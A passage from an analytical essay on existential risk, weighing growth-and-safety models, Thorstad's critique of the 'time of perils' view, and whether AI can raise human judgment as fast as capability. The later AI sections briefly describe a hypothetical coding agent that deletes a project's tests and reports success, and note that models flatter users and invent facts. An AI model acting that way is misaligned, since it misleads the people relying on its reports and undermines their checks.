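where A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. The rest, 1 − x, is what they give up for safety, including the money they forgo by banning risky processes. The exponent α is above zero, so at an unchanged policy better technology always means more danger. The exponent β now says how strongly risk depends on the share consumed. The hump still appears. In a footnote they say that they believe the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the draft.

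Thorstad also doubts that societies can make themselves safer simply by moving workers and scientists into safety work, since safety research can be dangerous. No number of workers could stop a large asteroid today, so full protection would require new deflection technology. But anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord and others think that developing the technology now would do more harm than good.

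The new equation does not settle this question, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. Under that assumption, a society can always lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all its gains from new technology into safety. They defend the assumption by saying that otherwise only a collapse of consumption to zero could prevent a catastrophe. This is a reason to hope the assumption is true, but not evidence that it is. If protective research often creates new weapons, β could turn out to be too small for the assumption to hold.

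Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and the answer can decide whether a modest delay is enough to make AI acceptably safe. In Gan's scenario for AI, which uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the final system's hazard without protection is about 57 times the limit, which is close to 1 percent a month. Safety knowledge would have to halve the danger almost six times. A modest delay would be enough if each halving took three months of a laboratory's entire computing power, but not if each took a year.

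Thorstad's remaining objection is that the hump depends on societies allocating resources optimally, which they do not. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the cost to others, and politicians with short terms neglect the distant future. A commenter on the 2019 draft, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, added that rival countries may pay for dangerous weapons however rich they become, because they fear conquest and wealth lowers the value of more luxuries but not of independence.

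In a rough calculation with the 2024 formula, if five equal countries each control a fifth of the world's hazard and care only about their own people, each takes account of a fifth of the harm its risk-taking does. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative numbers, and with the value of the future held fixed, the hazard at any given level of technology is about 3.6 times what a single planner would allow, once all five have started to make sacrifices. The hazard eventually falls at the same long-run rate as it would under a single planner, but it peaks higher and starts falling later.

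Worse policy can reverse the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. Policy multiplies the danger by 1/(1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t) raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If technology speeds up and the exponent becomes 1.5, the total grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever falls to zero. This is very close to what Sagan feared, since judgment improves steadily but power grows faster. The optimistic result requires safety policy that responds to the danger. It assumes a planner who knows the hazard, weighs it correctly and can bind everyone, and such a planner already has most of what this report calls collective judgment. Wealth can make up for impatience,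 but the model doesn't show that it can make up for ignorance or rivalry.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a timing problem specific to AI. If a powerful AI system's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth adds to the danger, the system may underestimate the risk and the sacrifices may never be made.

Current spending does not show whether society is being prudent or negligent about existential risk. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing this risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation and of safety work done for other reasons. In their model, a society that has not yet reached the turning point is right to spend nothing, so low spending could reflect good judgment. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argued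 in 2024 that governments should be doing far more even if they discount the future at the usual rate.

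## Would greater wisdom make humanity safe?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner has good judgment from the start, but real societies would have to acquire it. The argument's fourth premise is that people can deliberately improve their judgment. A modest version of this premise is easy to accept, because people have improved schools, courts and treaties. But a modest gain may not make humanity safe. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out how soon the danger would have to fall, and to what level, for humanity to expect a long future.

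### How soon and how far

Thorstad is arguing with people who think existential risk is very high, perhaps 20 percent this century. They also think reducing it is astronomically valuable, worth far more than fighting poverty or disease, because so many people could live in the future. Thorstad argues that these beliefs conflict, though they seem to support each other. If the danger stays high, humanity probably has no long future to protect.

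He starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and someone cuts it by a tenth, to 18 percent, for this century only. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries' worth of value, counting this one, because 1/0.2 = 5. The cut raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so it is worth 2 percent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2 percent, survival would be worth fifty centuries, but cutting the risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, so the cut would still be worth a tenth of a century. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century, however high the risk was.

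The time of perils hypothesis changes the model. The risk is now r per century for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a lower level, s, for good. If an act cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and a century has value v, then

value of the cut = f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v·(1 − s)/s

The expression v·(1 − s)/s is the value of the future after the danger has passed. The first term cannot exceed the value of one century, so a large result has to come from the second. The table gives some of Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for a cut of a tenth when r is 20 percent.

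| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Take the case with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent. The cut again adds 2 points to the chance of getting through this century. If humanity does get through, it has this century's value, which counts as 1. It then has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next century, which adds 0.8. The same 80 percent chance takes it into the safe period, which is worth 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 percent, and that adds 799.2. The total is 801 centuries, and 2 percent of that is 16. (A draft of the paper has 160 in its running text for this case, but its table and formula give 16.)

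If the danger lasts ten centuries, humanity has about a 13 percent chance of surviving the nine after this one, so the cut is worth only 2.8 centuries. If it lasts fifty centuries, the chance of surviving the other forty-nine is about one in 56,000, so the safe period adds almost nothing, however safe it is.

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to sacrifice a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

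For greater wisdom to give humanity a long future, it has to come within a few centuries and cut the risk per century from 20 percent to about 0.1 percent. A smaller improvement is worth much less, even if it is permanent. Cutting the risk by 90 percent in this century and every later one would still leave a risk of 2 percent per century, and the expected gain would be 45 centuries.

The same formula can also support working on wisdom. If the danger lasted ten centuries and the later risk were 0.1 percent per century, bringing the safe period forward by one century would be worth about 27 centuries, roughly ten times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. With two dangerous centuries, lowering the later risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per century would raise the value of the future from about 65 centuries to about 641. So Thorstad's main argument against relying on wisdom is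 that nobody has shown how to get it.

### "Thin on details"

Sagan and Ord expect the danger to pass if humanity becomes wise enough. Thorstad calls this argument "thin on details", because neither explains much about what becoming wise would involve, why people should expect a dramatic increase in wisdom, or how greater wisdom would lower the risk quickly and permanently.

Bostrom comes closest to naming a trend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes, insights accumulate and people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable but thinks such moderate, familiar trends could not reduce risk many times over. He notes that even Bostrom's optimist does not claim that greater sanity alone would end the danger. Ord's estimates give Thorstad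 some support. Literacy and schooling spread enormously in the twentieth century, yet Ord puts existential risk at about one in a hundred for that century and one in six for this one. Better education did not bring the risk down, though it may have kept it from rising further.

Ord relies on his concept of civilizational virtues, which humanity can have as a group even if its members lack them. Humanity could become more patient, for example, even if the average person did not. Thorstad tests the idea on two of the virtues, unity and patience.

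A united humanity would act for everyone's safety, whereas each state now acts mainly for its own citizens. Thorstad observes that some countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. Uniting with the rest of the world would multiply the number of people such a country acts for by at most twenty, so reducing existential risk could become at most twenty times as important to it. He calls this "nothing to sneeze at" but still far short of what the optimists need. If the risk fell in proportion, from 20 percent to 1 percent, the cut in the table would be worth 1.6 centuries even with only two dangerous centuries.

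The twentyfold limit holds only for India and China, the only countries with at least 5 percent of the world's people. The multiple is about 24 for the United States, which has about 4 percent, more than 50 for Russia, and about 300 for North Korea. The risk also doesn't have to fall in proportion to how much governments care about it. In the game between two racing countries, a modest concern for the rival's losses is enough to stop both from building, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 10 percent to zero. An enforceable treaty would have the same effect without making either government care more. So Thorstad's limit applies only to how much unity would change governments' motives, and nobody has calculated how much safer unity would make the world.

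Thorstad accepts that institutions can make governments more patient. Some countries have set up citizens' assemblies or commissioners to speak for future generations, and such changes have led governments to pay more attention to climate change. But he doubts that a largely impatient public would make great sacrifices for people in the far future, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. This fits the experience of Hungary, where parliament appointed an independent commissioner for future generations in 2008, then folded the office into that of a general ombudsman from 2012. Yet voters in many countries have tolerated independent central banks for decades, though these banks sometimes raise interest rates against the public's immediate wishes. People will apparently accept some institutions more patient than themselves, at least when the sacrifice is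 moderate and the benefit comes within their lifetimes.

### Is there reason to expect more wisdom?

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, defines a civilizational virtue as an acquired trait of a civilization that produces good outcomes or is good in itself. He thinks the reasons behind the behaviour also matter, so a world that avoids war only because everyone fears annihilation is peaceful but lacks the virtue of peace. His clearest example is care for the environment. Scientists noticed dangers, activists publicised them, and governments and international bodies turned the concern into laws and treaties that guide later behaviour. Scientific institutions work similarly, because they can correct the mistakes of biased researchers without first making each researcher unbiased.

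Historians could look for "becoming wise" as this account describes it, but it doesn't include a rate of progress. Sandberg also concedes that humanity currently has too little control over its collective actions, because states answer to no higher authority. To the objection that economic or social laws fix the course of history whatever anyone intends, he replies, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that new ideas change history and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. For example, a particular group of people meeting in 1944 designed the Bretton Woods monetary system, which shaped the world economy for decades. If that is right, wisdom can grow, but because new ideas are unpredictable, nobody can promise that it will grow enough within two centuries.

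In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) expects scientific and moral knowledge to keep growing with the help of better education and better tools for thinking, which is a reason for optimism. He points out that a well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and regarded slavery as natural. Researchers worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Even so, MacAskill describes the evidence for the time of perils view as "merely informal arguments", which are not based on data and generally not on extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms. The growth he describes is also mostly in knowledge, and two governments can both know exactly how dangerous a technology is and still race to build it.

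Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, expects the danger to increase. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), a blog post he wrote after reading *The Precipice*, he argues that more powerful technology gives people more ways to make a catastrophic mistake or destroy humanity on purpose. He thinks only a strong argument that people's inclinations or abilities will permanently change could justify expecting the risk to fall and stay low.

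Schwitzgebel doubts such a change because of competition. Wherever some groups make sacrifices to keep everyone safe, other groups can benefit without contributing. A selfish group might adopt a profitable technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying humanity, and prosper for centuries before the disaster happened. Stopping it might take a war, or a contest of deception that the cautious side could lose. Cooperation is also dangerous, because people might depend so completely on one worldwide system that a single failure would kill everyone. Schwitzgebel concludes that many future generations will face an extinction risk of perhaps one in a hundred or more per century, which humanity could not survive for a million years.

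His argument is strongest where a group that shows restraint loses out to its competitors. A treaty can remove that disadvantage by making cheating unprofitable, as the test ban of 1963 largely did. He doesn't estimate how often such treaties are possible, so he has identified a pressure against wisdom but hasn't shown that it can't be overcome.

### Existential security and the long reflection

Ord presents wisdom more as a goal than as a forecast. He calls the goal existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", and the forum post *What is existential security* collects the passages of *The Precipice* that describe it. Reaching it requires preserving humanity's potential by dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, and protecting that potential by changing norms and institutions. Ord compares the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second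 to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. People would not have to foresee every future danger, as long as they took each new one seriously from the start.

Ord wants humanity to bring existential risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it. He does not think it has to reach zero, a target he considers impossible and potentially harmful. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last 100 more centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares the total risk over time to a budget that all generations share.

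This replies directly to Thorstad, who assumes that the later risk is constant. Suppose there are two dangerous centuries, and then the risk follows Ord's schedule, starting at 1 percent. MacAskill notes that the Earth will stay habitable for something like a billion years, or ten million centuries. If humanity's future is that long, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 145,000 centuries, compared with 1.6 in Thorstad's table. The risk could even fall more slowly. If the later risk were 1 percent in the first century, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, a catastrophe would be certain eventually, but humanity would still have about an 85 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

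The length of the dangerous period still matters just as much. If that period lasts fifty centuries, the 145,000 falls to about 3. Ord's reply therefore changes what wisdom has to do after the danger passes, but it does not give humanity more time to become wise.

Ord gives two reasons to think existential risk could realistically fall over time. First, some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once, such as founding an institution that investigates existential risks, so a constant effort could make the risk fall steadily. This assumes that institutions keep working, which is not guaranteed, since governments let treaties lapse. Second, the number of possible dangerous inventions may be limited, so people would eventually have no new ones to discover. Nobody knows whether this is true, and it does not depend on wisdom.

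Security is the first of three phases in Ord's plan. In the second, the long reflection, humanity works out what it wants to do with its future, and in the third it achieves its potential. *The Long Reflection*, an online guide from You On AI, describes the second phase as the alternative to "locking in" one set of values, and so as a deliberate effort to keep humanity's options open. The order of the phases makes the demand on wisdom easier to meet, because people would need enough prudence to survive the next few centuries but could settle the larger question of aims later, with more time and knowledge.

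Russell would probably have objected that keeping humanity's options open cannot be neatly separated from choosing its aims. To keep options open, people have to stop anyone from closing them, for example by seizing power or irreversibly spreading one set of values. That requires an authority that reaches every state, and whoever runs it will already have aims. The long reflection postpones the choice of ultimate aims, but people still need to agree on how to share power while they think, and rival states would hardly find that easier.

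### Are the rival forecasts any better?

Thorstad treats the time of perils hypothesis as a surprising claim that needs good evidence. A commenter on an earlier online version of his argument replied that every alternative is surprising too. If existential risk is high now, it can hardly have been this high for most of human history, because humanity has survived so long. So it rose recently, and it will either stay high or come down. The commenter saw no reason to think that staying high is much more likely, and concluded that a lack of positive arguments for the time of perils should not push anyone's confidence in it below about 10 percent.

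Another commenter answered that Thorstad's target is narrower. The optimists need the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be very low, and only a small share of the scenarios in which risk falls again meet both conditions. Risk could also climb steadily, swing up and down, or make rare jumps and stay at each new level, and several of these patterns make a long dangerous period more likely. The original commenter granted that he had overlooked the swings. He also admitted a problem with comparisons from ordinary life, since a person's risk of death often returns to normal after an illness but hardly ever falls far below it. A later risk of 0.01 percent per century would equal Ord's estimate of the risk from nature alone, so technology would have to add almost nothing.

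Even a small chance of a very long future can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Someone who gives Ord's schedule only a 1 percent chance of coming true, and counts the other 99 percent as worth nothing, would still value the cut in risk at about 1,450 centuries. A reader of *Against Longtermism* made a similar point to Schwitzgebel, who conceded that if a 1 percent chance of permanently low risk is reasonable, his argument from competition cannot work alone. So Thorstad needs people to be either very confident that there is no time of perils or unwilling to let unlikely but enormous benefits decide what they do. Showing that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive is not enough. Some philosophers are unwilling to let such benefits decide, and MacAskill says that nobody yet has a good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value.

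### Necessary or sufficient

Part of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that wisdom is sufficient for survival with the claim that it is necessary. Parfit, whom MacAskill quotes, thought that acting wisely over the next few centuries would carry humanity through its "most dangerous and decisive period", which implies the first claim. Sagan's warning that people will destroy themselves if they gain only power implies the second. Neither claim implies the other. Wisdom could be necessary without being sufficient, just as knowing how to swim is necessary for swimming across a wide channel but doesn't guarantee reaching the other side.

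Thorstad quotes Sagan's warning as a sharper version of the appeal to wisdom, but he doubts that any gain in wisdom people can realistically expect would lower the risk enough. Someone could share this doubt and still believe Sagan that humanity needs more wisdom to survive, but they would then have to conclude that humanity probably won't last. Sagan's warning, if true, is no reason to think people will gain the wisdom they lack.

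Greater wisdom would not guarantee humanity's survival. Wise people could still perish from a hidden danger like the one Bostrom describes, in which a technology turns out to be fatal although careful people had good reason to think it safe. Humanity might also survive without becoming wise, through luck, by spreading into space, or through growing wealth if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right.

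Thorstad considers space in detail because Sagan also thought that every surviving civilization must become spacefaring. Settlements on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, out of a total of one in six. A colony on Mars would do little against an engineered disease that travellers could carry there, or against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. Distances of many light-years might give more protection, since settlers would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere. But settlements that distant are many millennia off, too late to shorten the dangerous period.

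A harder exception is a world government that keeps people safe but is otherwise bad. Sandberg notes that Bostrom's "singleton", a world order able to act as one agent, could be good at reducing risk and still be "a profoundly unvirtuous state". If such a government ensured survival, wisdom would not have been necessary to survive. But if its rule were permanent and people had no way to change it, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. So people might survive without wisdom about their aims, but they would need luck to avoid such a future.

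For most practical purposes, the weaker claim that better judgment lowers the risk by some amount is enough. Even the smallest figure in Thorstad's table, a tenth of a century, is a tenth of the value of everything that happens to everyone alive in a hundred years. Lowering the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 18 percent would prevent about 160 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now living, not counting future people. Thorstad agrees that benefits to people alive today may justify some work on existential risk, and his argument does not apply to that work. He rejects ranking it above all other work because of the distant future.

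He also says in a footnote that he will not address the argument that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), the earlier version, likewise claims only that the arguments "which do not appeal to AI" are too weak. Some commenters complained that he had omitted the main reason many people believe in a time of perils. Others thought it fair to deal first with the arguments most common in the academic literature, since the claims about AI would need a separate paper.

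## Can AI raise the quality of judgment as fast as it raises capability?

Thorstad set aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils. A modest version of that argument is that AI can improve people's judgment about as fast as it increases their power, so the gap between the two need not widen. Judgment has grown slowly partly because every generation has to learn it again, and because a wise adviser can sit in only one meeting at a time. Software has neither limit, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and build what one version learned into the next.

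### Pointing AI labour at judgment

In April 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, announced an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt reasoned that AI will automate more kinds of thinking and will also confront people with new high-stakes decisions. People choose better when they understand the issues and have wise advisers, so if machines come to supply much of the advice, its quality will matter a great deal. Clay and Ontiveros write in the journal *Metaphilosophy* that they expect AI tools to speed up philosophy, with an effect that could be comparable to that of the invention of writing. They argue that philosophers are obliged to help develop these tools.

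The most practical proposals come from *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It lists forecasting systems that would warn of new technologies and their consequences, fact-checkers that would show people which sources to trust, and tools that would help people think through moral questions. It also proposes automated negotiators that could search for deals human diplomats miss for lack of time, and AI arms inspectors that could check compliance with agreements without leaking a state's secrets.

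The tools for agreement matter because prudent rivals can race each other to disaster. In the game between two countries, when inspectors caught half of all violations, a ban held only if the penalty for cheating exceeded 10 points. If AI inspectors caught nine in ten, a penalty of about 5.6 points would be enough.

Forethought also asks people to plan for "abundant cognition", a world in which thinking is plentiful. A government could then re-examine its whole strategy whenever it learned a new fact, where today it might do so once every few years. Negotiators could consider a huge range of possible treaties and work out what each possible coalition would think of them.

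Companies will build the profitable tools without encouragement, so Forethought recommends working on the neglected ones, for example by collecting records of past mistakes to use as training data, or by devising ways to measure how well a negotiating tool performs. Even a few months' gain could matter if a protective tool then arrived before the danger it protects against. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them.

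Copying an AI adviser produces more advice, but not necessarily better advice. If 101 advisers each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. If all 101 are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they tend to be wrong together, and the vote is hardly better than asking one of them. Copying therefore improves judgment only where the advisers are already better than chance and make different mistakes.

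### The 2024 essay competition

The essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy drew ninety entries. The judges split $25,000 between four top prizes and ten runners-up, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

Rudolf Laine's prize-winning essays distinguish two ways of solving a problem. A chess player can calculate possible moves on the spot, or can recognise the position from thousands of earlier games. Laine calls the second way amortised optimisation and thinks much of wisdom consists of it. Stored experience is most useful when the world changes slowly, so he expects its relative importance to decline as AI speeds up change. If he is right, AI makes existing wisdom less useful while increasing the need for wisdom. Laine thinks AI could make up part of the loss by simulating unfamiliar situations, but he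 finds it hard to see how it would help people who are thinking about a problem in entirely the wrong terms.

The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, doubted that stored experience makes a judgment wise. He wrote that people can do great harm by blindly copying an inherited practice, and that a wise person knows why the practice works and whether it still applies. Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, argued against the aim of the competition. He thinks of wisdom as intuition that a person can state but not justify. He believes early advanced AI systems should give reasons that people can check, so he would rather have careful reasoners than machines that offer wise sayings.

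Manley concluded that the competition had mixed two goals, improving human thinking and making AI systems themselves wise. An AI system can do the first without being wise. Richard Yetter Chappell, for example, proposed a map of the philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered, and people could check it against the papers. The second goal is harder, and Manley was less sure that anyone should want it.

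Few entrants had built anything, though Maximilian Noichl had run a pilot that mapped part of the literature on the philosophy of AI, and Paal Kvarberg had prototypes of a tool that represents a person's beliefs as a network of probabilities. Another judge, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs an AI company, wanted work that clarified the concepts, used sound reasoning and connected to experiments. He thought the winning essays had, on average, 1 to 1.5 of these three features.

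### Does wisdom compound?

Many AI researchers expect or fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each generation speeds up the next. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong (2024) asks whether wisdom could grow in the same way.

Leong argues that having some wisdom makes it easier to acquire more, because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions need questioning. He would prefer this growth to happen in a group of people and AI advisers, or among several cooperating organisations, that improve one another's decisions, rather than inside one machine. The group must start with some wisdom, but he thinks it may not need much, mainly enough to avoid being too ideological to change course. And because the wisest people are not always the cleverest, he suspects that modest AI models might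 be enough, in which case a wisdom explosion could start before an intelligence explosion.

A small calculation shows what this compounding depends on. Suppose a group considers many proposed changes to the way it makes decisions. A share g of the proposals are improvements, the rest do an equal amount of harm, and the group judges each proposal correctly with probability p. Then

average gain per proposal = g·p − (1 − g)(1 − p) = p + g − 1

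Suppose a fifth of proposed changes are improvements. Out of every hundred proposals, a group that judges correctly 90 percent of the time will accept 18 good changes and 8 bad ones, and will become wiser. A group that judges correctly 70 percent of the time will accept 14 good changes and 24 bad ones, and will become less wise even though it believed each change was an improvement.

Wisdom can compound, because a group that judges proposals more accurately gains more from the next round. But this happens only if the group's initial chance of judging a proposal correctly, p, exceeds 1 − g, where g is the share of proposals that are good. That threshold is low only if good proposals are common, and it rises if the group adopts the easy improvements first, because a smaller share of the remaining proposals are good.

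Leong also believes that a wisdom explosion would be safer than an intelligence explosion. He argues that reckless people are less likely to want wise advice, and that those who get it may realise their foolishness. But this depends on the kind of advice, because the abilities Leong hopes for include wise strategy and wise coordination, and a conqueror would want both. Russell's warning that competence does harm when the aims are foolish also applies to advisers.

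Leong concedes that developers can train intelligence on problems whose solutions they already know, or in a simulator, and that this is harder to do for wisdom. He thinks this important difference means only that developers must take more care. In the calculation above, known solutions push p close to 1.

### Choosing between methods

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues are more specific about what AI lacks. The group includes psychologists and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. They define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve, such as when the values at stake cannot be measured on a common scale, nobody can assign probabilities, or the situation is unlike any in the past.

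People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about causes, and formal procedures. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost". Johnson and colleagues think the ability to manage these methods, which they call metacognition, is central to wisdom. It involves finding the information a method needs, choosing between methods that disagree, and checking that the result makes sense. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she sees that he knows more about the patient's history.

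Johnson and colleagues call this the weak link in AI. Language models can sort mathematics problems by the method that would solve them, and can monitor some of their own internal activity. But they often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Their explanations of their reasoning do not always match the process that produced the answer.

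Ordinary training may not fix this, because developers mostly reward a model for its answers, not for how it reached them. A model can then imitate a wise person's decisions without the judgment behind them, or please a human rater for the wrong reason. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognise when a strategy such as humility is called for, and then training it to use that strategy. Alternatively, developers could reward a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right. Both methods still need someone who knows which strategy is right.

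One proposal is to give models the dilemmas that psychologists use to study wise reasoning in people, and have experts score the reasoning. Its proponents do not think any such test can replace real-world experience, so they say society must integrate these systems slowly. That is sensible advice, but it weakens the hope that judgment can grow as fast as capability, because developers can release a stronger model every few months, while users may need years to learn whether a model's advice is wise.

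### Where nobody can check the answer

Leong's concession and Johnson's worry about training are both part of the main technical objection. AI systems learn best when something can score their attempts. A program can check proofs or run code thousands of times an hour, and developers adjust the model towards whatever scored well. Nobody has a comparable way to score answers about what humanity should aim for.

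Forecasts of rare events are also harder to check than forecasts of rain, which can be checked every day. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 5 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the record will take about 73 years to favour the first forecaster by twenty to one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has written about this problem since at least 2010. He calls the subject metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he observes that machine-learning systems do badly with inputs unlike their training data, extrapolating almost at random. People can sometimes notice that a situation is new, feel confused and reason their way through it, as when they ask whether insects deserve moral concern. Dai suspects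 that philosophy may be a general method for solving problems, but a very slow one, since people have argued over some questions for thousands of years.

Dai also gives a reason for hope. People have used philosophy to develop faster methods, such as logic and the scientific method, that now solve whole classes of problems without philosophers. If someone could work out what makes philosophical reasoning good, developers would have something to train AI towards. In an earlier post, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai guesses that very few people have thought seriously about this, so there may still be easy discoveries to make.

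In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared future AI philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time often had four or six fingers even when the rest of the picture was superb. He feared that AI would similarly fall behind in philosophy while science and technology raced ahead. Image generators have since become much better at hands, but anyone can count fingers, so users complained and developers knew what to fix. The flaws in a bad argument about the value of future generations are harder to see.

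In *Architectural Wisdom*, the Stanford computer scientist Chang (2026) argues that wisdom does not follow from intelligence. He says an intelligent system accepts a goal and pursues it, while a wise one asks whether anyone should pursue that goal. He imagines a coding agent that is told to clean up a software project, deletes the tests and reports success. The project looks tidier but no longer has tests to catch faults.

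Chang relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He adds that language models still flatter their users and invent facts, although they are far more capable than those of three years ago. He wants developers to add a separate layer that decides, before a system acts, how far ahead to count the consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo.

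Orthogonality shows that an intelligent system could be unwise, but not how often one will be. A model that learns from the writings of people who deliberated well might pick up some of their habits, and Chang concedes that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence is not sharp. Models still flatter and make things up, but that doesn't show whether they are doing so less often. Chang offers no empirical test and accepts that wisdom is currently harder to measure than intelligence. His layer would also have to recognise which human authorities are legitimate, which he admits is difficult when wrongdoers have taken control of an institution.

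### Results so far

If the objection is right, AI should do worse as its answers get harder for people to check. The results fit this pattern fairly well.

Mathematics is the easiest case. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has answers that a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI score was about 5 percent. About fourteen months later, in September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, or 42 out of 43, on a corrected set, and had then solved the one problem no AI had yet solved.

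Human experts had made mistakes too. Epoch's June 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But mathematicians have ways to settle who is right, so Epoch could find and fix the errors.

Anthropic's August 2026 trial of automated alignment researchers also gave its agents a clear target. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the company gave the agents ten failures to work on. The agents therefore didn't have to decide which failures mattered, which is the part of a researcher's work that most resembles judgment.

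Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left much more to the agents. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Two papers are too few to establish a rejection rate, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the agents could do the work that has a clear test of success, but people who knew the subject found their papers inadequate.

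Forecasts are harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than open-ended research, because the answers become known, but only later. The platform Metaculus runs seasonal cups in which entrants give probabilities for dozens of events and are scored once the outcomes are known. A system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer cup of 2025, and in 2026 an AI won one of the cups. Luck can decide a single cup with so few questions, but it is less likely to explain AI's improvement over several seasons. The questions mostly concern events a few weeks or months away, so the cups give little evidence about how well anyone can foresee a new kind of catastrophe.

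The best-known experiment on deliberation is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published it in *Science* in October 2024. People in small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafted several statements that the group might support, and another predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

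The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, equivalent to four people in every hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. The result also held in an online assembly whose members reflected the British population.

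The human mediators were other participants, however, and a professional might have done better. The members never talked to one another, and the system did not check whether what they wrote was true. A group can also agree on something false, or unfair to people outside it. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help people find wording they agree on, but weaker evidence that it helps them decide well.

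To show that a kind of judgment scales, researchers need at least two measurements of it, taken as AI improves. They have these for mathematical reasoning and, more loosely, for forecasting over a few months. For helping a group to agree, they have one encouraging result, from a model several generations old, which is not enough to show a trend. The trials by Kirgis and colleagues are a first measurement of open-ended research, and AI did poorly in them. None of these experiments measured whether AI is getting better at choosing aims or foreseeing unprecedented disasters.

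### Can people supply the missing checks?
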